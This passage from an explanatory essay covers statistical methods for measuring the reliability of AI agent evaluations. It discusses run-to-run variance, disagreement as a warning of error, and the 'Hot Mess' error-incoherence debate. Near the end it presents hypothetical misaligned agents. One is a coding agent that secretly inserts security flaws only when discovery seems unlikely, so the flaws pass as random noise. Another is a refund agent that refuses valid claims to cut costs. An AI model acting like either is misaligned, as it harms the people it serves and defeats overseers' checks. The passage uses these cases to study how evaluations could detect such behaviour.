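Trajectories typically diverged within the first 1% of their length. For DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent, the simpler of the two scaffolds, the median first difference was at token 5 at temperature 1 and token 56 at temperature 0. If the chance of diverging were the same at every token, a median of 56 would imply a chance of about 1.2% per token, and two runs would stay identical for 1,000 tokens only about four times in a million. Almost all pairs of long runs diverge, including pairs in which both runs succeed, so divergence alone is not a useful warning of failure.

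Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to have more variable outcomes because differences between runs have more time to accumulate. This is plausible, but they didn't compare short tasks with long ones to test it. An agent can also recover from an early difference, for example by searching again when its first search finds nothing.

### The spread of single-run scores

Bjarnason and colleagues made ten passes through the benchmark, where most evaluators would have made one, so they could measure how much the score depends on luck. The gap between the best and worst pass ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across the 12 combinations, and the standard deviation ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points. The standard deviation is the better summary because the gap tends to grow with the number of passes. Published improvements of two or three points may therefore be due to chance when they are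 based on one pass per agent.

The standard deviation was no lower at temperature zero for any of the six pairs of model and scaffold, and for four it was higher. For Qwen3-32B on nano-agent, it rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points. But a standard deviation estimated from ten passes is imprecise, and chance could easily produce a ratio of that size, so it is doubtful that temperature zero really increases variance. The setting can also affect performance. DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks on nano-agent at temperature 1 but only 20.4% at temperature zero, so an evaluator who chose zero for reproducibility would have measured a much worse agent.

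### Splitting the variance

How many runs an evaluator needs depends on how the variance of outcomes divides between tasks and runs. The formula for this split, already used to compare agents A and B, takes only a few steps to derive. Let *Y* be the outcome of one run on a randomly chosen task, 1 for success and 0 for failure. As before, *p* is the agent's success rate on a task and *m* is the mean of *p* over tasks. The mean of *Y* is *m*, and because 1² = 1 and 0² = 0, the mean of *Y*² is also *m*. The variance of *Y* is therefore *m* − *m*². Adding and subtracting the mean of *p*² gives

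*m* − *m*² = (*m* − mean of *p*²) + (mean of *p*² − *m*²)

The first bracket, *W*, is the mean of *p*(1 − *p*), the variance within tasks. The second, *V*, is Var(*p*), the variance between tasks.

Suppose an evaluator gives an agent *N* tasks with *K* independent runs each. If the question is how far the score would move on the same tasks, only *W* matters, and

standard error on the same tasks = √(*W* / (*NK*))

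If the tasks are a sample and the question is how the agent would do on others like them, the luck of the sample matters too:

standard error for tasks of this kind = √((*V* + *W*/*K*) / *N*)

For agents A and B, which both have a success rate of 90% on 100 tasks, the results are:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance between tasks, *V* | 0.09 | 0 |
| Variance within tasks, *W* | 0 | 0.09 |
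| Total | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Standard error on the same tasks, one run each | 0 | 3.0 points |
| Standard error on the same tasks, ten runs each | 0 | 0.95 points |
| Standard error for tasks of this kind, one run each | 3.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Standard error for tasks of this kind, ten runs each | 3.0 points | 0.95 points |

Ten runs per task give a much better estimate for agent B but don't improve the estimate for agent A, whose evaluator should spend the money on more tasks instead. The share *V*/(*V* + *W*) is the intraclass correlation, which Mustahsan and colleagues propose as a measure of how stable an agent evaluation is. It is 1 for agent A and 0 for agent B.

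An evaluator has to estimate *W* and *V* from the observed shares *p̂*. The estimate of *W* is the average of *p̂*(1 − *p̂*) over tasks, multiplied by *K*/(*K* − 1). The variance of *p̂* between tasks overestimates *V* because it includes random variation from the runs, so the evaluator subtracts *W*/*K*. For example, with five runs per task, Agent B's observed shares would have a variance of about 0.09/5 = 0.018 even though all its tasks are equally hard, and the subtraction brings this back to about zero.

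Run-to-run variance can be estimated much more precisely from the results on individual tasks than by the common shortcut of taking the standard deviation of the runs' total scores. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares the two methods on 100 simulated tasks with a success rate of one half and five runs each. The estimates based on the five totals had about 500 times the variance of the task-level estimates. They were typically wrong by around 70%, compared with around 3% for the task-level method.

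The decomposition also makes it possible to say how close real agents are to A or B. For the coding agents, *W* is roughly 500 times the squared standard deviation of the scores, because the benchmark has 500 tasks:

| Model and scaffold, at the recommended temperature | Mean score | Standard deviation | Share of variance within tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% | 0.7 points | about 18% |
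| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% | 1.1 points | about 26% |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 1.5 points | about 50% |

These shares rest on ten totals each, so any of them could be wrong by half. They still suggest that at least half of the variance comes from differences between tasks. Wang finds that on many benchmarks the success rates of individual questions roughly follow a beta distribution with parameters *m* and 1 − *m*. This distribution is U-shaped, with most questions either very easy or very hard for the model. Under it, exactly half of the variance comes from differences between questions and half from differences between runs of the same question.

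### Choosing the number of runs

Suppose a developer changes an agent and wants to know whether its score on a fixed benchmark has improved by at least Δ points. Each version makes *n* passes, and the score of a single pass has standard deviation σ. The average of *n* passes has variance σ²/*n*, so the difference between the two versions' averages has standard error σ√(2/*n*).

By the usual 5% standard, the developer accepts a difference as real if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. A true difference of exactly 1.96 standard errors would pass this test only half the time, because the observed value is as likely to fall below the true one as above it. To pass 80% of the time, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. So Δ must be at least 2.80 × σ√(2/*n*), which rearranges to

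*n* ≥ 2 × (2.80 × σ/Δ)²

For a gain of one point and a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the right side is 2 × 1.96² = 7.7, so each version needs eight passes. Bjarnason and colleagues give these numbers for the lowest, median and highest standard deviations in their data:

| True difference | σ = 0.7 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
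| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of passes needed. At the median standard deviation, detecting a one-point gain takes 36 passes for each of two versions, or 36,000 runs in total on a benchmark of 500 tasks. A developer who can't do that many runs should say that the test cannot detect gains that small, which is more informative than reporting no improvement.

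The table assumes that σ is known. If the developer has to estimate it from the same few totals, the entry of eight passes rises to nine, and the entries of one and two are too low, since a standard deviation can't be calculated from one pass. Estimating σ from the individual tasks largely solves this problem, but it requires at least two runs per task.

More seriously, the calculation covers only run-to-run variance. It can show that the new version is better on these 500 tasks, but not that it is better at fixing software in general, however many passes are added. For this reason, Wang criticises error bars that ignore the choice of questions. He recommends comparing two models question by question, because the same questions tend to be hard for models of similar ability, so much of the variance between questions cancels. As a rule of thumb, the standard error of the difference between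 two models with one run per question is about √(*m*(1 − *m*)/*N*). With 500 questions and success rates near 50%, this is 2.2 points, so a lead of less than about 4.4 points could be chance.

A number of runs that is ample for estimating a benchmark score can be far too small for estimating the success rate on a single task. If an agent's true success rate on a task is *p* = 0.5, an estimate from ten runs has a standard error of 16 percentage points. An operator can therefore have a fairly precise estimate of the agent's average variability without knowing which tasks it varies on.

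### A noise floor

The noise floor is the difference between two measurements that arises when nothing relevant has changed. Chen (2026) measured one almost by accident in *CausalOdyssey*, a system for diagnosing rare diseases with four components that all use the same language model. The first, the Diagnostician, ranks the possible diseases. The other three check the top diagnosis, suggest a further test and write a summary, but cannot change the ranking.

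Developers often remove a component and rerun the system to find out what that component contributes. Chen did this for each of the three components that follow the Diagnostician, using lists of 10 and 30 candidate diseases, and measured how often the system ranked the correct disease first for 624 patients. All six differences should have been zero, but they ranged from −1.76 to +2.40 points because every rerun called the Diagnostician again at a temperature of 0.3. Removing the component that writes the summary appeared to improve diagnosis by 2.40 points, and a developer who didn't account for variation between runs might have deleted it.

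None of the six differences was statistically significant, so a standard test would have prevented the mistake. But Chen notes that papers on such systems routinely attribute single-run differences of this size to components. The six differences also aren't independent, because the three at each list length share one reference run. An unusually lucky or unlucky reference run would shift all three in the same direction.

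Most of the variation did not show in the total score. In the rerun with the −1.76-point difference, the first diagnosis changed from right to wrong for 34 patients and from wrong to right for 23, a net loss of 11. If each of these 57 changes is equally likely to go either way, the standard deviation of the difference is √57/624, or 1.2 points, and about 95% of such differences would lie within 2.4 points of zero. Any developer can measure a noise floor by running the unchanged system twice, and Chen recommends reporting it next to the effect of removing a component.

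### A design that separates the sources

Repeating runs with one scaffold and one judge measures only the variance between runs. Among the coding agents, Devstral-2 beat DeepSWE-preview by 32 points on the nano-agent scaffold (63.5% to 31.4%) but by only half a point on R2E-Gym (34.9% to 34.4%). Part of this difference may be because R2E-Gym allowed 100 tool calls rather than 500 and DeepSWE-preview had been trained with it. Whatever the cause, repeated runs on only one scaffold would not have revealed how much the comparison depends on the scaffold.

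Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, studied this problem with 30,859 runs from 22 benchmarks. They define reliability as the share of the variance in scores that reflects the differences one wants to measure. On nine of the benchmarks, rankings of complete agents, each a model with its scaffold, had reliabilities between 0.935 and 0.994. Rankings of the models alone ranged from 0.148 to 0.841. The formula for ranking models is

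reliability = *M* / (*M* + *T*/*n*ₜ + *S*/*n*ₛ + *R*/(*n*ₜ*n*ₛ))

Here *M* is the variance of the models' lasting ability, *T* is the variance from models suiting particular tasks, *S* is the variance from models suiting particular scaffolds, and *R* is the remaining variance. The evaluation uses *n*ₜ tasks and *n*ₛ scaffolds. Adding tasks reduces *T*/*n*ₜ and the last term but doesn't change *S*/*n*ₛ. If *M* and *S* are equal and there are two scaffolds, reliability can't exceed 1/(1 + 0.5) = 0.67 even with infinitely many tasks. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, Hardy and colleagues estimate that infinitely many tasks would raise reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153.

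Public leaderboards rarely repeat the same combination of task, model and scaffold, so Hardy and colleagues could not separate run-to-run variance from effects specific to each combination. To separate them, an evaluator has to plan a crossed design, in which every task is run with every scaffold and every judge marks every run. For one model, 100 tasks with three scaffolds and five runs of each combination would take 1,500 runs, and two judges would produce 3,000 marks. Differences between judges' marks on the same run show the effect of the judge, and differences between runs of the same task with the same scaffold show the run-to-run variance.

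A hierarchical model can estimate all the sources at once. For pass-or-fail marks, it describes the log-odds of a pass, which is the logarithm of the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing:

log-odds = average + task + scaffold + judge + task × scaffold + task × judge + run

Each term after the average is a random deviation with a mean of zero and its own variance, and fitting the statistical model means estimating those variances. The "task × scaffold" term covers tasks that are unusually easy or hard on one scaffold. The run term is the same for all marks of one run. If a program marks each run once, the statistical model has no judge or run term, because the randomness in each outcome already represents the variation between runs. Comparing several AI models requires adding terms for the AI model and its combinations with task and scaffold. Pan and colleagues recommend this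 kind of analysis to check whether an agent that seems better overall merely suits the chosen tasks.

Three scaffolds provide little information about scaffolds in general. Hardy and colleagues use a Bayesian version of the model, which combines the data with cautious prior assumptions to avoid extreme estimates. Their measure of agreement between scaffolds on Online-Mind2Web still has a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577. With so few scaffolds, an evaluator should also report the score for each one separately.

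The estimated variances show where the next dollar should go. Suppose that, on the ordinary scale of scores, judges differ with a variance of 0.01 (a standard deviation of 10 points), and that *V* and *W* are both 0.09. With one judge, 100 tasks and five runs per task, the error variance of the average score is

0.01/1 + 0.09/100 + 0.09/500 = 0.01108

The judge contributes 90% of the variance in the average mark, although differences between tasks contribute nine times as much variance as the judge to a single mark. Averaging over 100 tasks shrinks the tasks' contribution, but the judge's stays the same because there is only one judge. This probably explains the 94% in *CyclicJudge*, where differences between conversation tasks were also the largest source of variance in single marks. Running each task fifty times instead of five would reduce the standard error from 10.5 to 10.4 points, while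 adding a second judge would reduce it to 7.8.

### What to record

For another team to repeat the measurement, the evaluator has to record at least the following:

- Model and server: the exact model version, the provider or hardware, the numerical precision, the software that runs the model, and its batching and caching settings.
- Decoder: the temperature, any restriction on which tokens it may choose, the random seed and the maximum length of input and output.
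- Scaffold: the code version, the full instructions, the tool definitions, the contents of memory at the start, the limit on tool calls, and the rules for retries, timeouts and shortening long conversations.
- Tasks and environment: the benchmark version, the identity of each task, the reasons for leaving any out, snapshots of databases and files, and the dates on which the agent used live websites.
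- Simulated users and judges: the model version, instructions and settings of each, or the code of the program that marks the runs.
- Runs: the number per task and when the evaluator chose it, the outcome of each run rather than only the averages, the treatment of crashes, and the complete trajectories.

Pan and colleagues would also log every permission check, human intervention, change to memory and effect outside the system. An evaluator needs these records to find safety violations in runs that succeeded. They advise retesting the affected parts whenever the model, instructions, tools or workflow change, because the earlier results may no longer apply.

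A second team that follows the recorded setup should still expect different trajectories, so it should judge the repetition by whether the scores agree within chance. If the standard deviation of scores across passes is 1.5 points and each team makes five passes, the difference between their averages has a standard error of 0.95 points. A one-point gap is therefore unremarkable, but a four-point gap suggests that the setups differ in some way that neither team recorded.

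## When disagreement between runs signals error and when agreement hides it

Run-to-run variance is a useful warning only if the tasks on which an agent varies are also the ones it tends to get wrong, which was the second premise of the early-warning argument. The usual reasoning is that an agent that gives different answers to the same question is uncertain, and therefore more likely to be wrong.

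When a question has one correct answer, disagreement between runs means that some of them are wrong. The share of correct runs can't exceed the share that give the most common answer. If six runs out of ten answer "1912" and four answer "1921", at most 60% of them can be correct. If all ten answer "1912", they are either all right or all wrong, so agreement doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy.

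The rest of the reasoning needs evidence. Runs can differ for reasons unrelated to uncertainty about the task, such as server load. An agent may also alternate between two acceptable answers. The arithmetic applies only to answers, because several routes can lead to the correct answer and a variety of routes therefore sets no limit on accuracy.

### Ten runs on each of 200 questions

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) tested the link between disagreement and error on 200 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark that requires looking things up. Each question came with ten paragraphs, two with the necessary facts and eight distractors. The agent had tools to search the paragraph titles, retrieve a text and submit an answer. Mehta ran four models ten times each on every question at a temperature of 0.7, for 8,000 runs in total, and counted how many different sequences of actions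 each model took across its ten runs on a question.

Mehta classifies tasks by the sequences of steps a model follows, regardless of its answers. A task is consistent for a model if the ten runs followed at most two different sequences, and inconsistent if they followed four or more.

| Model | Accuracy, all tasks | Sequences per task | Accuracy, consistent tasks | Accuracy, inconsistent tasks | AUROC |
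|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 2.3 | 86.4% | 60.3% | 0.62 |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 2.4 | 85.9% | 53.1% | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.7% | 4.2 | 82.3% | 64.7% | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 3.2 | 86.5% | 41.2% | 0.78 |

All four models were more accurate on consistent tasks, by 18 to 45 percentage points, and the gaps are all very unlikely to be due to chance. But accuracy on inconsistent tasks was still 41% to 65%, so an operator who treated every inconsistent task as a failure would often be wrong.

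The AUROC in the last column is calculated over tasks rather than runs, and a task counts as failed if its majority answer is wrong. For Gemini, the disagreement score was the number of different sequences. For the other three models, it was the entropy of the answers, −Σ *q* log *q*, where *q* is the share of runs giving each answer. Entropy is zero when all ten answers agree and grows as they spread out. Mehta reports whichever score worked best for each model on these same questions, so the figures are probably a little higher than they would be on new questions.

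An AUROC of 0.62 makes a poor alarm. Based on the published precision and recall, Claude's alarm went off on 88 of the 200 questions. It caught 21 of the 33 questions with a wrong majority answer, and the other 67 alarms were false. An operator could use Gemini's alarm, which went off on 43 questions and caught 31 of 57 wrong answers.

These scores also can't identify which of a task's ten runs failed. All runs of a task share one disagreement score, so failed runs always tie with successful ones and the within-task AUROC is exactly 0.5. The scores are available only after the runs finish. When Mehta used only the agreement between runs at their second step, the AUROC fell to between 0.49 and 0.60.

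Mehta compared disagreement with a cheaper signal, the model's stated confidence. After each run, an extra request asked the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. On 100 questions with five runs each, disagreement did better for all three models tested:

| Model | AUROC, disagreement | AUROC, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.74 | 0.48 |

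Combining the two signals didn't help, which is unsurprising when one performs close to chance. If about 20 of the 100 questions had wrong answers, each AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.07. Claude's difference could therefore be due to chance, but Llama's is too large for that. The comparison used only one way of asking for confidence, and another might work better.

When Mehta ran the models on 50 software tasks from SWE-bench and measured how much the number of steps varied, they fell into the same order from least to most variable: Claude, GPT-5, Gemini, Llama. Four models would fall into the same order by chance one time in 24. But success rates were available for only ten of the tasks, so the experiment doesn't show that disagreement predicts failure in coding.

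### Hard questions

A hard question can cause both disagreement between runs and error. The agent searches in several directions because nothing obvious turns up, and it also tends to get the answer wrong. Disagreement would then be a symptom of difficulty, and an operator might learn nothing from it that they couldn't learn by other means.

Mehta checked this by sorting the questions into three groups based on the four models' average accuracy. The table gives accuracy on consistent tasks minus accuracy on inconsistent ones, in percentage points.

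| Questions | Claude | GPT-5 | Llama | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 26.1 | 32.8 | 17.6 | 45.3 |
| 132 easy | −0.5 | 6.8 | 11.2 | 16.5 |
| 32 medium | 6.4 | 15.0 | 6.7 | 34.3 |
| 36 hard | −5.8 | 8.9 | −5.6 | −4.2 |

Most of the original gaps shrink a great deal, so difficulty explains much of the link, but not all of it. After adjusting for difficulty, the correlation between the number of sequences and accuracy was −0.49 for Gemini, −0.16 for GPT-5 and Llama, and 0.01 for Claude. Mehta attributes Claude's result to a ceiling effect, because Claude got nearly all the easy questions right whichever sequence it followed. The adjustment may be too strong. Each model's own accuracy makes up a quarter of the difficulty measure, so the adjustment removes some of the effect under study.

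On hard questions, the gap reverses for three models. Models were consistent on these questions in 61 cases, and the marking program counted 52 of them as wrong. It accepted an answer only if the answer contained the reference text or the reference text contained the answer, so it rejected "Kelly Osbourne" where the reference was "Kelly Lee Osbourne". One annotator judged that about 30% of the 52 were correct. The rest were real mistakes that the agent repeated across runs. With a more lenient marking rule, all four gaps on hard questions became positive, at 9 to 16 points.

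An operator deciding which questions to send to a person hardly needs to know why a question is likely to fail, but the confound matters a lot to a developer who hopes to raise accuracy by making the agent more consistent. Mehta's test of different temperatures, on 20 questions with five runs each, suggests that this wouldn't work. At temperature zero, Claude and Gemini had the same accuracies (85% and 75%) as at 0.7. They also followed the same sequence in every run of a given question, so disagreement between runs could no longer warn of errors.

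### Consistent or not, right or wrong

Crossing the two distinctions gives a grid of four kinds of task. Mehta counts a task as right or wrong by its majority answer:

| Share of the 200 tasks | Claude | GPT-5 | Gemini | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent and right | 67.5% | 61.5% | 52.0% | 25.0% |
| Consistent and wrong | 10.0% | 9.0% | 9.0% | 5.5% |
| Inconsistent and right | 10.5% | 7.5% | 14.0% | 38.0% |
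| Inconsistent and wrong | 5.5% | 7.0% | 19.0% | 14.0% |

The columns don't add up to 100% because tasks with exactly three sequences belong to neither group.

An alarm that goes off when an agent's runs take different routes works well on two of these kinds of task. It stays silent when the agent is consistent and right, and goes off when the agent is inconsistent and wrong. It also goes off when the agent is inconsistent but right, which happens so often with Llama that almost three in four of its alarms would be false. It misses the tasks that the agent consistently gets wrong.

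Claude is the most consistent and most accurate of the four, but it also has the highest proportion of errors from tasks it consistently gets wrong, at 61% compared with 25% for Llama. An operator who moved from Llama to Claude would see fewer errors, but a check for variation between runs would miss a larger share of them.

### Withholding answers and taking votes

An operator who has three answers to the same question can use them in two ways. Majority voting returns the most common answer. Selective answering returns an answer only if all three agree, and otherwise returns nothing or passes the question to a person. Both methods depend on whether the answers agree, regardless of how the agent reached them.

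| Model | One run | Vote of three | All three agree | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

Voting added 0 to 2 points. Selective answering added 6 to 14 points for Llama, Claude and GPT-5, and about 1 point for Gemini.

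A made-up set of 100 yes-or-no questions shows how this can happen. Suppose the agent always gets 60 right, always gets 10 wrong, and has an even chance on the other 30. A single run scores 75% on average. Taking the majority answer from three runs doesn't help, because it still has an even chance of being right on those 30. With selective answering, the agent answers only when all three runs agree, which happens on the 70 fixed questions and, on average, a quarter of the other 30. It then answers an average of 77.5 questions and gets 63.75 right, which is 82%. Requiring more runs to agree would eventually exclude all 30 uncertain questions, leaving 60 right answers and 10 wrong ones, so accuracy can't rise above 86%.

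Voting helps only when the correct answer is the most common one but doesn't appear every time. An answer with an 80% chance of appearing in each run wins a vote of three 90% of the time, but an answer with a 20% chance wins only 10% of the time, so across a benchmark, losses on some questions partly cancel gains on others. Earlier researchers gained 5 to 17 points from voting on reasoning problems without tools. Mehta suggests that agents gain less because an early mistake, such as searching for the wrong person, sends the rest of the run in the wrong direction. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it, for example by correcting the search and restarting the run from that point.

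The two gains aren't directly comparable, because selective answering gets its higher accuracy on fewer questions. Per 100 questions, Claude with a vote of three gives about 82 right answers and 18 wrong ones. With selective answering, it gives 54 right and 8 wrong, and leaves 38 unanswered. The operator avoids 10 wrong answers but loses 28 right ones, which is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least 2.7 times as much harm as a right one does good. That condition easily holds for medical dosages but probably not for film recommendations. Either method triples the cost of running the agent, to between 3 and 15 cents per question in this experiment.

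Measured by routes, Gemini is consistently wrong on only 9% of tasks, the same as GPT-5, so the grid can't explain why selective answering helps GPT-5 but not Gemini. The answers can explain it, because Gemini answered 64.7% of the questions unanimously and got 26.6% of those wrong, which is 17% of all questions. Many of its wrong answers must therefore have come from runs that took different routes to the same mistake. For Gemini, varied routes are a better warning of error than varied answers, and agreement between answers is weak evidence that they are correct.

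After one wrong answer, the chance that two more runs would repeat it is about 26% for Llama, 32% for GPT-5, 41% for Claude and 62% for Gemini. This is the share of questions with three identical wrong answers divided by the error rate of a single run. Some of these repeats will be correct answers that the marking program rejected.

Three matching answers are also weak evidence that the agent would keep giving the same answer. An answer that the agent gives in 70% of runs will appear three times in a row about a third of the time. The level of agreement isn't a direct measure of the probability that an answer is right. It differed from actual accuracy by 9 to 17 points on average, depending on the model.

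### Bias and variance of error

Statisticians have long described the difference between repeatable and unrepeatable mistakes in terms of bias and variance. Bias is the distance between an agent's average result and the correct one. Variance is the spread of individual results around that average. If error means the average squared distance from the correct result, then

error = bias² + variance

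If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average score is the chance of a pass, *p*. The correct score is 1, so the squared bias is (1 − *p*)². The variance is *p*(1 − *p*). Their sum is (1 − *p*)(1 − *p* + *p*) = 1 − *p*, which is the failure rate.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, define error-incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance. They add up the variance over all tasks and divide by the total error:

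error-incoherence = Σ *p*(1 − *p*) / Σ (1 − *p*)

For pass-or-fail results, this is the chance that a second run succeeds, given that the first one failed. It is 0 for agent A and 0.9 for agent B.

Error-incoherence is closely related to the split of variance used earlier to choose the number of runs. Dividing *W*, the variance within tasks, by the failure rate 1 − *m* gives

error-incoherence = *m* × (share of variance within tasks)

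where *m* is the average success rate. For Devstral-2, one of the coding agents discussed earlier, this gives 0.635 × 0.26, or about 0.17, so a retry would fix roughly one failure in six. The formula also shows a drawback. If two agents have the same split of variance, the more accurate one has the higher error-incoherence, although nothing about the pattern of its mistakes need be less orderly.

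A high error-incoherence doesn't mean that the agent is guessing. Take a question with four options, and write each answer as a list with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. If an agent picks at random, its squared bias and variance are both 0.75, so its error-incoherence is 0.5. Error-incoherence approaches 1 only when the agent is nearly always right, which puts its average answer close to the correct one.

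### The Hot Mess experiments

The idea behind the paper comes from Sohl-Dickstein (2023). He pointed out that fears of misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend, usually assume that a very intelligent system would pursue its goal consistently. He argued that it might instead be a "hot mess", as people often are, with no consistent goal. He later joined Hägele and colleagues in testing whether language models' mistakes are more like the consistent pursuit of an unintended goal or more like the behaviour of a "hot mess".

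The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and open Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, all from 2025 or earlier. The tasks included GPQA (graduate-level science questions), MMLU (general knowledge) and SWE-bench (fixing bugs in real software). The models also answered other questions, such as whether they would accept changes to their training goals. In most experiments, the researchers collected at least 30 answers per question.

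On SWE-bench they applied the pass-or-fail formula to each of the software tests that a solution has to pass. For multiple-choice questions they asked the commercial models for a probability for every option, and used a version of the decomposition based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence *D*, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

error = *D*(*y* ‖ *f̄*) + average of *D*(*f̄* ‖ *f*)

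Here *y* is the distribution that puts all the probability on the correct option, *f* is the distribution from one run, and *f̄* is the geometric mean of the runs' distributions, rescaled to add up to 1. The first term is the bias and the second is the variance. Results with squared error were similar.

Their most robust finding is that error-incoherence was higher on questions where the model used more reasoning or the agent took more actions. This held for all the models and kinds of task. On an open-ended question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different reply in nearly every sample.

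Longer reasoning usually means a harder question, so the team also compared runs of the same question, splitting them at the median length. The longer half had clearly higher error-incoherence, although both halves were about equally accurate. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation. For many questions, only a few answers have a short plausible justification, while more have a long one. The longer runs would then end in more varied answers because of the questions, not because of anything in the model.

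In a further experiment, the team instructed models to reason longer, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If length itself caused inconsistent errors, error-incoherence should have risen. Unusually long runs probably occur when the model has run into difficulty, which causes both the length and the inconsistency.

The results on size are mixed. As Qwen3 models got larger, error-incoherence fell on easy MMLU questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy. It also rose with size in a toy experiment, in which small networks learned to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function, because larger networks reduced their bias faster than their variance. The third piece of evidence is a survey of opinions, in which one group of people ranked AI models, animals, people and organisations by intelligence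 and another group ranked them by coherence. The entities ranked as more intelligent were also ranked as less coherent.

Hägele and colleagues also averaged several answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question. With *E* answers, the variance fell to about 1/*E* of its original value and the bias didn't change, as theory predicts. Averaging can therefore reduce only the error that comes from variance, and they note that it is often impossible when actions can't be undone.

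Mehta calls agents' errors systematic, while Hägele and colleagues find that variance dominates errors on long tasks. The two results are compatible because Mehta's HotpotQA runs took only about three to eight steps, and the trend Hägele and colleagues found would predict fairly repeatable errors on tasks that short. Voting can also fail to help when variance is high, if the wrong answers are more common than the right one.

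### What error-incoherence shows about goals

Hägele and colleagues take their results as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. The blogger RobertM objects in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that their measure of incoherence can't support this. Because it is a ratio, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 counts as almost completely incoherent, although it hardly ever fails and might pursue a goal very effectively. A broken model that gives the same output to every input would count as perfectly coherent, even though it pursues no goal. RobertM adds that bias can come from a lack of ability as well as from a wrong aim, as it did in the toy experiment, where the small networks were biased because they couldn't follow the algorithm.

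Sohl-Dickstein replied that the model in RobertM's first example would be a much better one to have. If it pursued an unintended goal, it would not pursue the same one in every run, so the damage would be less likely to add up. He wrote that a model that schemed against its makers would show up as bias because it would consistently achieve an outcome they don't want. He agreed that a broken model that always gives the same output counts as coherent.

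The reply is right about a schemer that acts in every run, but not about one that acts only in some. Suppose a coding agent always aims to weaken a company's security but inserts a flaw in one run out of ten, when a chance feature of the run makes discovery seem unlikely. The probability of a run without the flaw is then *p* = 0.9, so the squared bias is 0.01, the variance is 0.09, and 90% of the error counts as variance. The flaws look like random accidents even though the aim never changed, because error-incoherence measures only whether outcomes repeat.

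RobertM points out that coherence stayed the same or increased with model size in most of the experiments. With the Gemma 3 models, for instance, error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions. Sohl-Dickstein answers that two of the three main settings show the opposite. But those two are the survey and the toy experiment, so RobertM's description seems fairer for actual language models.

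The criticism changed the paper's language. In another reply, in the discussion of RobertM's post, the research team conceded that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The revised abstract replaces "incoherence" with "error-incoherence", and the accompanying blog post now describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent. Sohl-Dickstein apologised for parts of the earlier blog post, which he called sloppy, but defended the paper.

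### An agent with the wrong objective

Suppose the refund agent has learned in training the goal of keeping the airline's costs down instead of applying its policy. A customer makes a valid claim for $800. The agent looks up the booking, reads the policy, finds a clause that seems to exclude the claim, and politely refuses. It repeats these steps in the same order in all ten runs.

If an airline's agent wrongly refuses the same request on every run, outcome consistency is 1 and the entropy of the answers is 0. Selective answering doesn't withhold the refusal, and voting returns the same answer. Comparing the decisions with the policy reveals an error that is entirely bias, though there seems to be no error if the airline judges the agent by the money it saves. Hägele and colleagues allow for this case by dividing bias into the agent's deviation from its training objective and that objective's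 deviation from what people intended. They expect the second part to dominate in capable models when developers specify the training objective badly.

To expose such an agent, an evaluator has to change the task instead of repeating it, using cases where the intended objective and the suspected one lead to different decisions. The valid $800 claim is one such case. Another is an $80 claim that the policy excludes, but if the agent refuses it, the airline has to pay for a $300 hotel room.

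| Agent | Valid claim for $800 | Excluded claim for $80, refusal costs $300 |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the policy | approves | refuses |
| Refuses whenever in doubt | refuses | refuses |
| Keeps costs down | refuses | approves |

The evaluator can't distinguish an agent that saves money from one that is merely overcautious using the first case alone, but can using both cases. One run per case is enough because the agent behaves the same way each time. The evaluator still needs several pairs of cases, since an agent may misread a single clause for some unrelated reason.

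A refusal might also have an innocent cause, such as a long conversation in which the policy no longer influences the decision. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes to tell such causes apart by repeating the relevant information just before the decision, or by giving the agent an explicit way to ask for more. If the refund agent then approves the valid claim, it had lost or lacked information. If it still refuses, a wrong objective becomes more likely. The post reports no results and invites others to try this.

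Both methods require the evaluator to suspect a particular objective and to know the right decision in each test case. If the airline has no particular objective in mind, it can have experienced staff decide a random sample of real claims without seeing the agent's decisions, then look for what the disagreements between staff and agent have in common. If the agent refused large valid claims in nearly all of these cases, the pattern suggests what the objective is, even though the agent decided each claim the same way on every run.

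## Premature convergence in single agents and groups

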